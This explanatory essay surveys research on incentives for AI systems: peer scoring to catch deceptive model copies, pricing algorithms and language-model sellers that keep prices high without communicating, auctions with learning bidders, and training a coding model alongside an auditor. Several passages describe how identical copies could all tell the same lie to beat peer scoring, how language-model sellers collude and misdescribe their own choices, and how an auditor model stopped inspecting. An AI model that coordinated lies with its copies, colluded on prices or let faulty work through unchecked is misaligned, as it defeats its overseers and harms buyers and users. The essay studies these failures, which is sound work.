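With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score worse than wrong ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. In comparisons between honest and deceptive versions of the same model, the honest version won on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. Such a score can be useful when averaged over thousands of answers, but it is weak evidence about any single answer.

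The training experiment also leaves the main theoretical claim largely untested. Because the answers were fixed before training, the experiment shows only that the scores can pick out better answers, not that a model which understood and pursued the scores would remain honest.

### Using beliefs to control actions

An AI agent may do harm through its actions as well as its reports. Bergemann and colleagues extend peer scoring to actions, as part of their model of agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. Their example has two agents and two states of the world, and can be read as two agents reviewing a plan that is either sound or unsound. Half of all plans are sound, and neither agent sees a fault in these. If a plan is unsound, exactly one agent, chosen at random, sees the fault. The designer wants both agents to approve sound plans and reject unsound ones, but each agent prefers to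 approve every plan.

An agent that sees no fault assigns probability 2/3 to the other also having seen none. An agent that sees a fault is certain that the other saw none. The designer uses these beliefs to calculate a quadratic score for each report.

| | Other reports no fault | Other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports no fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports a fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent averages 2/9 more by being honest too, whether or not it saw a fault. An agent that saw no fault averages 5/9 by reporting none and 1/3 by inventing one. An agent that saw a fault averages 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it.

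The designer then has to make the agents act on the reports. The reward subtracts whatever the agents would gain from approving, so they no longer care which action they take. It is also infinitely negative for any action other than the prescribed one. Both agents therefore report honestly, approve the sound plans and reject the others.

The general result holds for any number of types and any rule the agents can follow, provided that every two types of the same agent hold different beliefs about the other agents. Let δ be the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs, and M the largest difference between two types' payoffs from the same actions. Multiplying the score by M/δ or more makes honesty optimal. If one type thinks another agent will report a fault with probability 0.8 and the other type thinks 0.2, δ is 0.72 and the multiplier is about 1.4M. If the probabilities are 0.90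 and 0.85, δ is 0.005 and the multiplier is 200M.

Bergemann and colleagues accept such multipliers because they treat rewards for AI agents as free and unlimited. Their agents also cannot decline to take part, so an honest agent's losses don't matter the way they did in the auction. But the theorem is about agents' payoffs, and multiplying a training reward by 200 doesn't necessarily multiply a network's payoff by 200.

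The designer also has to know what each type believes. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by letting the expert estimate the probabilities, whereas Bergemann, Koh and Morris include each type's beliefs in its definition. To do this, they build a universal type space for AI agents, though they grant that present agents may not have such elaborate beliefs about one another. Bergemann and Morris had argued in 2005 for mechanisms that don't depend on such details. In the new paper, they and Koh present their result as a benchmark and suggest that it might motivate more robust mechanisms.

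### Models that make the same mistakes

Peer scoring depends on correlation between the agents' information. If that information were independent, every type would have the same beliefs about the other agents, and no bet could separate the types. Correlation becomes a problem when models share mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen between the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from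 the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement among models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

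Suppose most models choose the wrong answer, A, to a legal question. One model believes A is correct and another knows the answer is B, but both expect the others to say A. Like Neeman's $100 and $40 bidders, the two have different information but almost the same beliefs about their peers. A payment that depends on the peers' answers therefore gives them almost the same incentives. If it rewards only agreement, the better-informed model earns more by giving the wrong answer.

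The method may work better with longer answers. Qiu and colleagues score the models' written reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words, which gives the expert much more information than a bare choice between A and B. They argue that a model which solves a tricky problem can often tell where others will go wrong, so its explanation may help the expert predict even mistaken answers. This may be why the method did best in mathematics and science. It looks less promising for general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

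### Identical copies

In the example with the plans, honest agents score an average of 2/3 across all the plans they review. If both agents always say they saw no fault, they average 7/9, and every unsound plan goes ahead. Separate agents would be tempted to break this arrangement, because an agent that reports a fault while the other stays silent scores 1. But a developer will often want to run several copies of one model, and copies have the same dispositions, so if one tends to stay silent, the other probably does too.

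Suppose the designer wants to know whether a model has a harmful aim. If the copies know that they are copies, each is certain that the other is harmful if it is harmful itself, and harmless if not. The beliefs of a harmful copy and a harmless one are therefore as different as possible, which meets the condition in the theorem. A harmful copy that lied alone would get a quadratic score of −1 instead of 1. But if both copies claim to be harmless, each scores 1, the same as if both had told the truth.

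Many mechanisms rely on catching a participant who lies while the others tell the truth. In Larionov's mechanism, for example, the designer can enforce any rule with as few as three agents by fining them all if their reports are inconsistent. Copies of an AI that all tell the same lie would avoid this fine because their reports would be consistent.

Qiu and colleagues saw a related failure in an experiment with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and an expert with 7 billion weights. The scores favoured honest copies when one copy was instructed to deceive, but favoured deceptive copies when two or three were. With a smaller expert of 360 million weights, the scores became unreliable only when three copies were deceptive. The method also worked with participants from three model families, so mixing models may help. But accurate models from different companies also tend to share mistakes, so mixing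 them doesn't guarantee independent judgement.

Peer scoring is more promising for information that differs between copies of a model, such as a fault in a file that only one copy has read. A harmful aim that training gave every copy is much harder to detect this way, because no copy has reason to expect another to report honestly.

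## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Peer scoring relies on each participant gaining by departing from what the others do, so it fails when copies of a model all give the same false report. Competition between sellers relies on the same incentive. It should bring prices close to cost, since a seller who charges much more than cost loses customers to anyone who charges a little less. But all the sellers earn more if none of them undercuts the others.

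American law bans agreements between sellers to fix prices. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), it has rested for well over a century on the assumption that prices will stay fair if sellers make no backroom deals. Many sellers now leave pricing to programs that learn from market data. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a case in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then programmed their software to charge them. The old rules could handle that case, but high prices are generally lawful if the programs reach them without any agreement or communication.

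### How Q-learning sets a price

Most experiments on this use Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it can charge. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) defines the situation as the pair of prices that two sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. In every period the program takes four steps.

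1. It finds the row for the last period's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes tries one at random.
3. It observes its profit and its rival's price, which together with its own price gives the next row.
4. It updates the cell it has just used and leaves the others alone.

The new estimate is (1 − α) × the old estimate + α × (this period's profit + δ × the highest estimate in the next row). The number α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the highest estimate in the next row is 5.20. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 4.94), or about 5.04. The program makes random choices less and less often, until it only follows its table. It never learns a model of demand or of its rival's goals.

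### Two sellers that stop undercutting

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, each unit costs 1 to supply. The two products differ slightly, so even competing sellers charge more than cost, about 1.47. A cartel would charge about 1.93. Each seller earns 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the cartel's price. If one seller cut its price from 1.93 to 1.65, it would earn 0.41 and its rival 0.19. But if the rival responded by charging the competitive price from then on, the undercutter would gain 0.07 once and lose 0.11 in every later period. A patient seller that expects this response will keep its price high.

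The researchers measured success by the profit gain, (π − πN)/(πM − πN), where π is a seller's average profit, πN its profit under competition and πM its profit under a cartel. An average profit of 0.32 gives a gain of 0.097/0.114, or 85%. The average gain in their main experiment of 1,000 sessions was also 85%, and other settings for learning and experimentation gave between 70% and 90%. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had designed them to cooperate.

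High prices could mean that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues tested whether undercutting would have been profitable. After the programs finished learning, they forced one to cut its price for a single period and then let both follow their tables. The other program cut its price in the next period, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and the two typically took five to seven periods to return to their old prices. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total profit of the program that made it.

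The programs also priced more or less competitively when punishment could not work. When they had no record of past prices, the profit gain was small. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly mattered, the gain fell to 16%, and the coarse list of available prices could account for most of that.

### Punishment, or a habit of the pair

Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel objected that strategies which are neither in equilibrium nor designed to punish can produce the same sequence of cut, retaliation and recovery. A proper test would have to consider every way of departing from the high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran such a test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of the pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best long-term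 plan against a program's fixed table, which undercut in ways the programs had never tried, raised profit by 17.5% on average.

Other results count against the idea that the programs deliberately punished price cuts. They reacted to a forced price rise in much the same way as to a cut. When they faced an opponent that would keep prices high until somebody undercut it, 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs and switched learning off, the average price fell most of the way to the competitive level.

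Calvano and colleagues had already found that coordination was largely specific to the pair of programs that had learned together. In their version, the programs kept learning after being matched with new partners, and they raised their prices again in less than a tenth of the original time. Calvano and colleagues also argued that the programs punished price cuts. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further in the next period, which is hard to explain if they were just drifting back to their earlier prices.

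Buyers pay the same high price whether threats or habit sustain it, but the remedy may differ. If threats keep prices up, developers can try to remove the threats. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026, *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*) substantially reduced collusion by adding a penalty for punishment-based strategies to the training reward, though sellers have little reason to adopt such a penalty. If high prices are a habit the two programs have learned, a new competitor may disrupt it, at least until the programs adapt.

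### Slow learning and the choice of algorithm

In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods to settle. At five minutes per period, that is about eight years. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but much of what a program learns with one partner is useless with another.

Newer algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that one kind can reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months at the same pace. Punishment made one-period undercutting unprofitable in 36% of the simulations, and in the rest the gains from undercutting were typically only hundredths of a percent.

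A more serious objection is that the result depends on the algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners which experiment enough do not collude, and that there is little evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), researchers trained a language model by policy gradient, a method that directly makes profitable choices more likely. They never saw it learn to collude, although a Q-learner did in the same environment. By contrast, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) found punitive responses between neural networks that were selling off the same asset. A regulator therefore can't infer much about one seller's software from tests of another's.

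### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, who studied German petrol stations before and after they adopted pricing software. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted it but not when only one had. There was no such increase at stations without a local competitor. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better judgement of demand alone should have helped isolated stations and lone adopters too.

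The study does not show how the software kept prices high. Firms seldom reveal what software they use, so Assad and colleagues had to infer adoption dates from changes in stations' pricing. The programs may have learned to punish undercutting, or they may have matched each other's prices so quickly that undercutting won few customers.

### High prices without threats

Sellers can also keep prices high when neither reacts to the other's price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, considers a seller that uses a no-regret algorithm. In the long run, the algorithm earns on average at least as much as any single fixed price would have earned against its rival's actual prices.

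Suppose two shops offer the same item, which costs them nothing, to a buyer who will pay up to $10 and picks the cheaper shop. Competition should bring the price close to zero. But shop B sets its price at random each day, regardless of what shop A does. It charges $10 on 40% of days, $6 on 25% and $3.90 on 35%. Shop A's best options are as follows.

| Shop A's price | Days on which it sells | Average revenue per day |
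|---|---|---|
| $9.99 | 40% | $4.00 |
| $5.99 | 65% | $3.89 |
| $3.89 | 100% | $3.89 |

A no-regret algorithm will learn to charge $9.99. Shop B sells on the other days and averages about $2.87, while the buyer pays $6.86 on average. Shop B could earn more for a while by charging $9.98 every day, but shop A would then learn to undercut it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved more generally that prices end up well above the competitive level when one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other does about as well as it can against that algorithm.

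A stricter standard, called no swap regret, rules this out. An algorithm meets it if it could not have earned more by replacing any one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. Shop B fails because it would have earned more by charging $9.98 on the days when it charged $3.90. If both sellers in a market of two meet the standard, the average price must converge to the competitive price. Regulators can check a program's records against this standard without having to establish what anybody intended.

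Economists usually ask whether a mechanism can withstand a group that agrees to act together. Novikov points out that the standard definitions therefore miss collusion that arises from how the participants learn, without any communication.

### Language models as sellers

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put copies of GPT-4 into the two-seller market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Each copy received recent prices and profits, its own notes, and instructions to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods, so the objection about slow learning doesn't apply to language models. How far prices rose depended on seemingly harmless details of the prompt.

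Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four sellers at a time, using the cheapest model from each of four companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) with reasoning at its lowest setting. In this market the competitive price is 1.33 and the cartel price is 2.05. Sellers have a strong incentive to undercut, since one that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods.

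| Sellers | Profit gain | Price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
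| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

GPT-5 nano's profits were low because its prices mostly drifted so far above the cartel's level that many buyers stopped buying, not because it competed. Buyers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel. Gemini also got stuck at its opening price of 3.00 in 4 of its 20 runs, and described this costly mistake as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

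Threats of retaliation probably explain little of why prices stayed high. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both lowered their prices during the first 30 periods and then barely changed them. After that, they responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, DeepSeek charged 1.79 and Gemini charged 1.85, but DeepSeek's profit gain was 87%, compared with 59% for Gemini. A court looking for the seller that had kept prices up would therefore identify Gemini, even though it gained less from the high prices than DeepSeek did.

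Mixing different models in a market did not reliably make it more competitive. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the average uniform market. The effects of particular pairings are uncertain because each had only 20 runs. Stronger models with more time to reason may also behave differently.

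The models' notes were also a poor guide to what they did. DeepSeek wrote about collusion in 34% of periods and Claude in 21%, even though DeepSeek's own markets were far more competitive. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models chose how much to produce. A prompt forbidding collusion did not reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

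### How auction rules change what learners do

An auction seller can choose the rules but not how the bidders learn. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learners compete in a million auctions for an object worth 1 to each. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Equilibrium theory for a single auction predicts bids of 0.95 under both first-price and second-price rules. Across 1,000 such experiments, revenue averaged 0.95 in the second-price auction and 0.24 in the first-price auction.

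Suppose both programs bid 0.20, so each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. In a first-price auction, one may learn that bidding 0.25 wins every time and earns 0.75, while higher bids only cost more. Its rival, now earning nothing, tries other bids and may also reach 0.25. Each then averages 0.375, which is less than their stored estimate of 0.40 for a bid of 0.20, so their bids drift back down. In a second-price auction, a program that outbids a rival at 0.20 earns 0.80 however high its own bid is. Nothing pushes its bid back down, so bids rise until both reach 0.95. The programs kept no record of past bids apart from their estimates, so they could not have been carrying out threats.

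Competition returned to the first-price auction when bidders learned, after each round, the lowest bid that would have won. They could then update their estimates for every bid, including those they had not made. If a program's rival had moved to 0.25, for example, the program could calculate that 0.20 would have earned nothing, and it stopped returning to 0.20. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched an advertising auction to first-price rules.

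These results may not carry over to real advertising. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that the results come entirely from Q-learning, while the main bidding systems on large platforms spread a budget over many auctions. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) defends first-price auctions for AI agents, partly because second-price auctions are vulnerable to collusion and require bidders to trust the auctioneer.

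### Auctions that pass work along

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses auctions to organise AI agents that work on a task in stages. The winner of each auction buys the unfinished work, improves it and sells it to the next agent, and the last agent collects the reward. Earlier theory had shown that second-price auctions could lead such agents to the best solution, but it assumed that each agent had an exact copy. With copies, the two highest bids are equal and the winner makes no profit, so agents have no reason to join.

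The opposite extreme, a market without competition, is worse. In a simulated translation market with only one agent for each pair of languages, an agent could buy the previous agent's work for almost nothing because no one bid against it. The previous agent then couldn't cover its costs and went bankrupt, which left earlier agents without a buyer, and eventually the whole market failed. Second-price rules kept the market going only if the platform paid large subsidies. Adding competitors with slightly different costs fixed the problem, although two of the four bidding methods still did poorly with only two competitors per language pair.

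The learning method also mattered in a market where agents searched for documents and wrote answers. The language models stayed fixed while small separate networks learned what to bid. The agents succeeded at 73.4% of tasks when the networks learned by a rule that raises bids after a loss and lowers them after a win, but at only 40.0% when they learned by PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. A single copy of the same model doing the whole task succeeded 48.4% of the time. PPO compared each profit with the past average, so when competition reduced profits, even winning bids counted as failures and the networks learned to bid too low. Gemp and colleagues leave the question of collusion to later work.

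### Mechanisms designed for learners

Designers can also take advantage of learning. In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020), Modibo Camara, Jason Hartline and Aleck Johnsen drop the usual assumption that the designer and the agent start with the same beliefs about the world. They assume instead that the agent will not overlook a better response for long.

Suppose an agent decides each day whether to inspect a shipment, at a cost of $1, and cannot tell beforehand which shipments are faulty. If records suggest that 10% of shipments are faulty, the designer can offer $11 for each fault found, so an agent that always inspects earns $0.10 a day on average. An agent that averages within one cent of this must be inspecting on at least 90% of days, whatever it believes. Camara and colleagues use a stricter kind of regret, measured separately for each forecast the designer makes. Their guarantee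 weakens as the agent's regret and the forecasting errors grow.

This approach could suit AI developers, who can measure a model's regret in repeated tests more easily than its beliefs. But a model with low average regret can still make a rare, disastrous mistake. A model whose weights stay fixed in use may also fail to learn from experience, and then the guarantee does not apply.

### Lying to one's own agent

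Advertisers often leave their bidding to learning agents, some of which the auction platforms provide. The advertiser tells the agent what an advertisement is worth, and the agent learns how to bid. Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan found in 2022 that when regret-minimising agents bid against each other, users can gain by lying to their own agents in second-price auctions, while telling them the truth is a dominant strategy in first-price auctions.

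The usual advice reverses because of what the losing agent learns. Suppose two users value an object at $10 and $8. In a second-price auction, the $8 user's agent soon loses every time. Every losing bid earns it nothing, so it has no reason to settle on $8. If its bids end up spread evenly between zero and $8, the winner pays $4 on average. But if the $8 user claims a value of $12, the other agent becomes the loser. If that agent's bids end up spread evenly between zero and $10, the $8 user wins at an average price of $5, for an average gain of $3.

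In a first-price auction, the losing agent can win by slightly outbidding its rival whenever the price is below its user's stated value, which pushes the winning bid up to about $8. If the $8 user claimed $12, their agent would win at about $10 and the user would lose $2. The first-price auction therefore gives users the incentive to be honest that Vickrey intended the second-price auction to give. With Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners, however, the first-price auction brought in a quarter as much revenue as the second-price auction. An auctioneer who doesn't know how the agents learn can't tell which format will work better.

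## Training a coding model and its auditor with rewards for both

A pricing program learns from the profits it makes in its market. A developer training AI models has more control, because it chooses the rewards and can change them while the models learn. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this control in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* to train two language models together, one that writes programs and one that looks for faults in them. They took this approach from the economics of crime.

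### Crime as a calculation

In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Criminals can have the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. Suppose an offence brings a gain of g if nobody inspects and a loss of F if somebody does. If the chance of inspection is p, the offender's average payoff is (1 − p)g − pF. With g = 1 and p = 0.15, raising F from 4 to 9 lowers the average payoff from 0.25 to −0.50.

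A heavier penalty can therefore replace some inspection, and it is often cheaper, because catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, while a fine costs society almost nothing. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the average outcome, a government does best to catch very few of them and punish those severely. But data on serious crimes in the United States suggested that the chance of conviction usually deterred people more than the size of the punishment, which in Becker's model means that offenders like risk.

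Becker's argument seems to suit AI models well, because a developer can make a training penalty as large as it likes, while a court can take no more than an offender owns. The developer could inspect the models' work very rarely and punish faults very heavily.

### When the auditor has incentives too

Becker's calculation takes the chance of inspection as given, but inspectors also weigh costs and benefits. Game theorists call this the inspection game, and Melvin Dresher applied it to arms control in 1962. Suppose a solver can cheat or be honest, and an auditor can inspect its work at a cost of c and earn R for catching it cheating. Each cell shows the solver's payoff first, then the auditor's.

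| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Solver cheats | −F, R − c | g, 0 |
| Solver is honest | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

If the auditor always inspected, the solver would stop cheating. The auditor would then lose c on each inspection without catching any cheating, so it would stop inspecting, and the solver would start cheating again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. If the auditor inspects with probability p, the solver is indifferent when (1 − p)g = pF, which gives p = g/(g + F). The auditor is indifferent when the probability of cheating times R equals c, so the solver cheats with probability c/R.

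Suppose g = 1, c = 1 and R = 10. With a penalty of F = 4, the auditor inspects 20% of the time and the solver cheats 10% of the time. Raising F to 9 cuts inspection to 10% but leaves cheating at 10%. To reduce cheating, the designer has to change the auditor's payoffs. Raising R to 20, for example, halves the cheating rate to 5%. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) states the general principle that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

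George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989, and Weissing and Ostrom (1991) answered that it holds only in some cases. It fails, for instance, if the auditor keeps the fine, because R then equals F, and raising F from 4 to 9 reduces cheating from 25% to 11%.

Increasing an auditor's reward can also lead to more cheating. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) considers an inspector who can commit to an inspection rate in advance. To see how higher rewards might then increase cheating, suppose that in the example with F = 9, each act of cheating also reduces the auditor's payoff by 0.5. If the auditor inspects slightly more than 10% of the time, the solver never cheats and the auditor loses about 0.10 per task. If it inspects slightly less often, the solver always cheats. With R = 3, the auditor would then lose about 0.30 per task, so it does better by preventing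 cheating. With R = 10, it would gain about 0.40, so it does better by letting the solver cheat and catching it about one time in ten.

### People are easier to deter

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the theory on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could inspect. A thief gained 5 points but lost points if an inspector caught the theft. This penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest. Inspectors lost 5 points for each inspection and gained 10 for catching a theft. In equilibrium, the heavier penalty should cut inspection from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%.

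In the sessions where the penalty rose halfway through, typical inspection rates fell from 48–56% to 31–40%. But typical theft rates also fell, from 54–66% to 33–46%. Sessions with the penalties in reverse order gave the same pattern. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) also found that fines deterred people in a laboratory inspection game.

Rauhut and Junker think punishment works because people reason imperfectly. They simulated players who remembered every round and always chose the option that looked better on that record. Rates of theft and inspection rose and fell, but their averages matched the theory, so heavier penalties did not reduce theft. When the researchers added random errors to the players' decisions, the swings shrank and heavier penalties reduced theft. If this explanation is right, heavy penalties may deter AI models less as the models get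 better at learning from experience.

### Two models and a search over rewards

Agarwal and colleagues base their theory on the inspection game. They assume that earlier training left the solver with some gain from cheating, for example because it rewarded plausible wrong answers over admissions of ignorance. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, and they don't assume that either model thinks about rewards. The equilibrium therefore describes where the pressures of training would balance, whatever the models' payoffs are.

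Their auditor is also penalised for false alarms, which makes cheating more common. With c = 1 and R = 10, a penalty of 2 for each false alarm raises the equilibrium rate of cheating from 10% to 25%. Since inspection uses resources, a designer would like an honest solver and an idle auditor, but this cannot be an equilibrium while unnoticed cheating earns more reward than honesty. Training may not settle at the mixed equilibrium either, because each model keeps adapting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training, hoping to hold the pair near a good state that fixed rewards would not sustain.

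In their experiment, the solver receives a programming problem and either writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor sees the problem and the program, then either accepts the program or writes one test that a correct program would pass and this one should fail. The benchmark's own tests then determine whether the program is right. The researchers assigned a value to each outcome.

| Outcome | Value to the designer |
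|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Solver's answer breaks off unfinished | 0 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, auditor misses it | −1.0 |

These values are the designer's goal, and the training rewards are a means to it. The researchers wrote eight sets of rewards. One rewards the solver more for abstaining, and another punishes both models for faults that the auditor misses. In each of 80 rounds, a control program picked one set, trained the solver for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75, and measured the average value on other problems. It picked by Thompson sampling, which favours sets that have recently done well but adds a random bonus that tends to be larger for sets it has tried less.

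Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model with about 7 billion weights. The researchers compared the result with three baselines: one trained the solver alone, one trained both models with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and one used the default set, the first of the eight, throughout. All had the same number of training steps, but training two models required generating more text and running more tests.

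### Fewer wrong programs

Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured the hallucination rate, their term for the share of all attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program. On 200 problems that the models had not trained on, with eight attempts at each, the rate fell from 61.9% in the first round to 28.6% in the last. The baselines finished between 59.8% and 62.2%, so the final rate was 52% lower than the best baseline's. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming contests, the rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% under fixed rewards of 0 or 1. Each figure comes from a single training run, so luck in training could account for part of the difference.

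A model can also avoid wrong programs by writing none. When the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of attempts. It wrote wrong programs on only 1% of attempts and correct ones on 1.5%. The solver trained with changing rewards was much more selective about when to abstain. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the problems it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all problems. On LiveCodeBench the figures were 99% and 85%.

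The original model submitted wrong programs for 85.25% of the LiveCodeBench problems, so forced answers were wrong about as often after training as ordinary answers had been before. The solver seems to have learned more about when not to answer than about how to program. That is useful if a wrong program does more harm than no program. But it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than the solver trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and on the designer's scale it scored below even the untrained pair of models.

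Agarwal and colleagues attribute the low score to the solver's frequent abstentions on a new mix of problems. The scale may also contribute, because it gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 for abstaining. If the auditor catches more than about 73% of wrong programs, submitting one scores higher on average than abstaining.

### An auditor that stopped inspecting

Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor almost completely stopped inspecting, and in round 46 it let 99.7% of programs through. Agarwal and colleagues see this as the conflict their theory predicts, in which the auditor has less reason to inspect as the solver becomes more reliable.

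But in the inspection game, cheating would lead the auditor to start inspecting again. That did not happen here, although well over half of the solver's attempts on unfamiliar problems were still wrong programs. The training method may explain this. It compares eight of the auditor's responses to the same program and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If the auditor lets 99.7% of programs through without inspection, about 98% of these groups will contain no inspections. All eight responses then earn the same reward, so there is nothing to strengthen. The auditor in an economist's model would notice that wrong programs had become easy to catch, but a trained auditor may never try inspecting and find this out.

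When the researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the same run, later solvers did better on average whichever auditor they were paired with. The pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, lost most of their coordination when given new partners. The auditor improved only early on, and the best pair combined the final solver with the auditor from round 22.

### How much the search contributed

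It is less clear that the search for good rewards caused the improvement. Over the 80 rounds, the control program chose each of the eight sets between 8 and 11 times, almost as evenly as if it had taken turns. Its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and the typical random bonus was more than fifteen times that range. None of the three baselines switched between the eight sets at random, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of searching from the benefit of variety.

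The fixed rewards also gave the solver little reason to abstain. The default set gives 0.1 both for abstaining and for a wrong program that the auditor misses, so once the auditor stopped inspecting, a wrong guess earned as much as abstaining. Under the fixed rewards of 0 or 1, abstentions and wrong programs both earned 0. Across the sets that the control program chose, the solver received an average of about 0.17 for abstaining and 0.02 for a wrong program that the auditor missed. Another useful baseline would fix the rewards at those averages. It might do badly, since the solver trained alone with 0.1 for abstaining abstained almost every time, and changing the rewards would then look more valuable.

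### Who decides what is right

The benchmark's tests checked every program, including those the auditor let through, so the researchers could penalise faults that the auditor had missed. A developer with such tests has little need for an auditor. The approach would be more useful for work that tests can't check, such as legal advice, where a person or a debate between models might have to settle a disputed answer.

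Agarwal and colleagues extend their theory to judges who make mistakes. Suppose a judge condemns 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The difference is 0.6, so with g = 1 and F = 4 the auditor has to inspect 33% of the time instead of 20% to keep the solver from gaining by cheating. If the judge condemns 55% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones, the difference is 0.1 and the required rate is 200%, so no amount of inspection would be enough and the designer would need a heavier penalty or a better judge.

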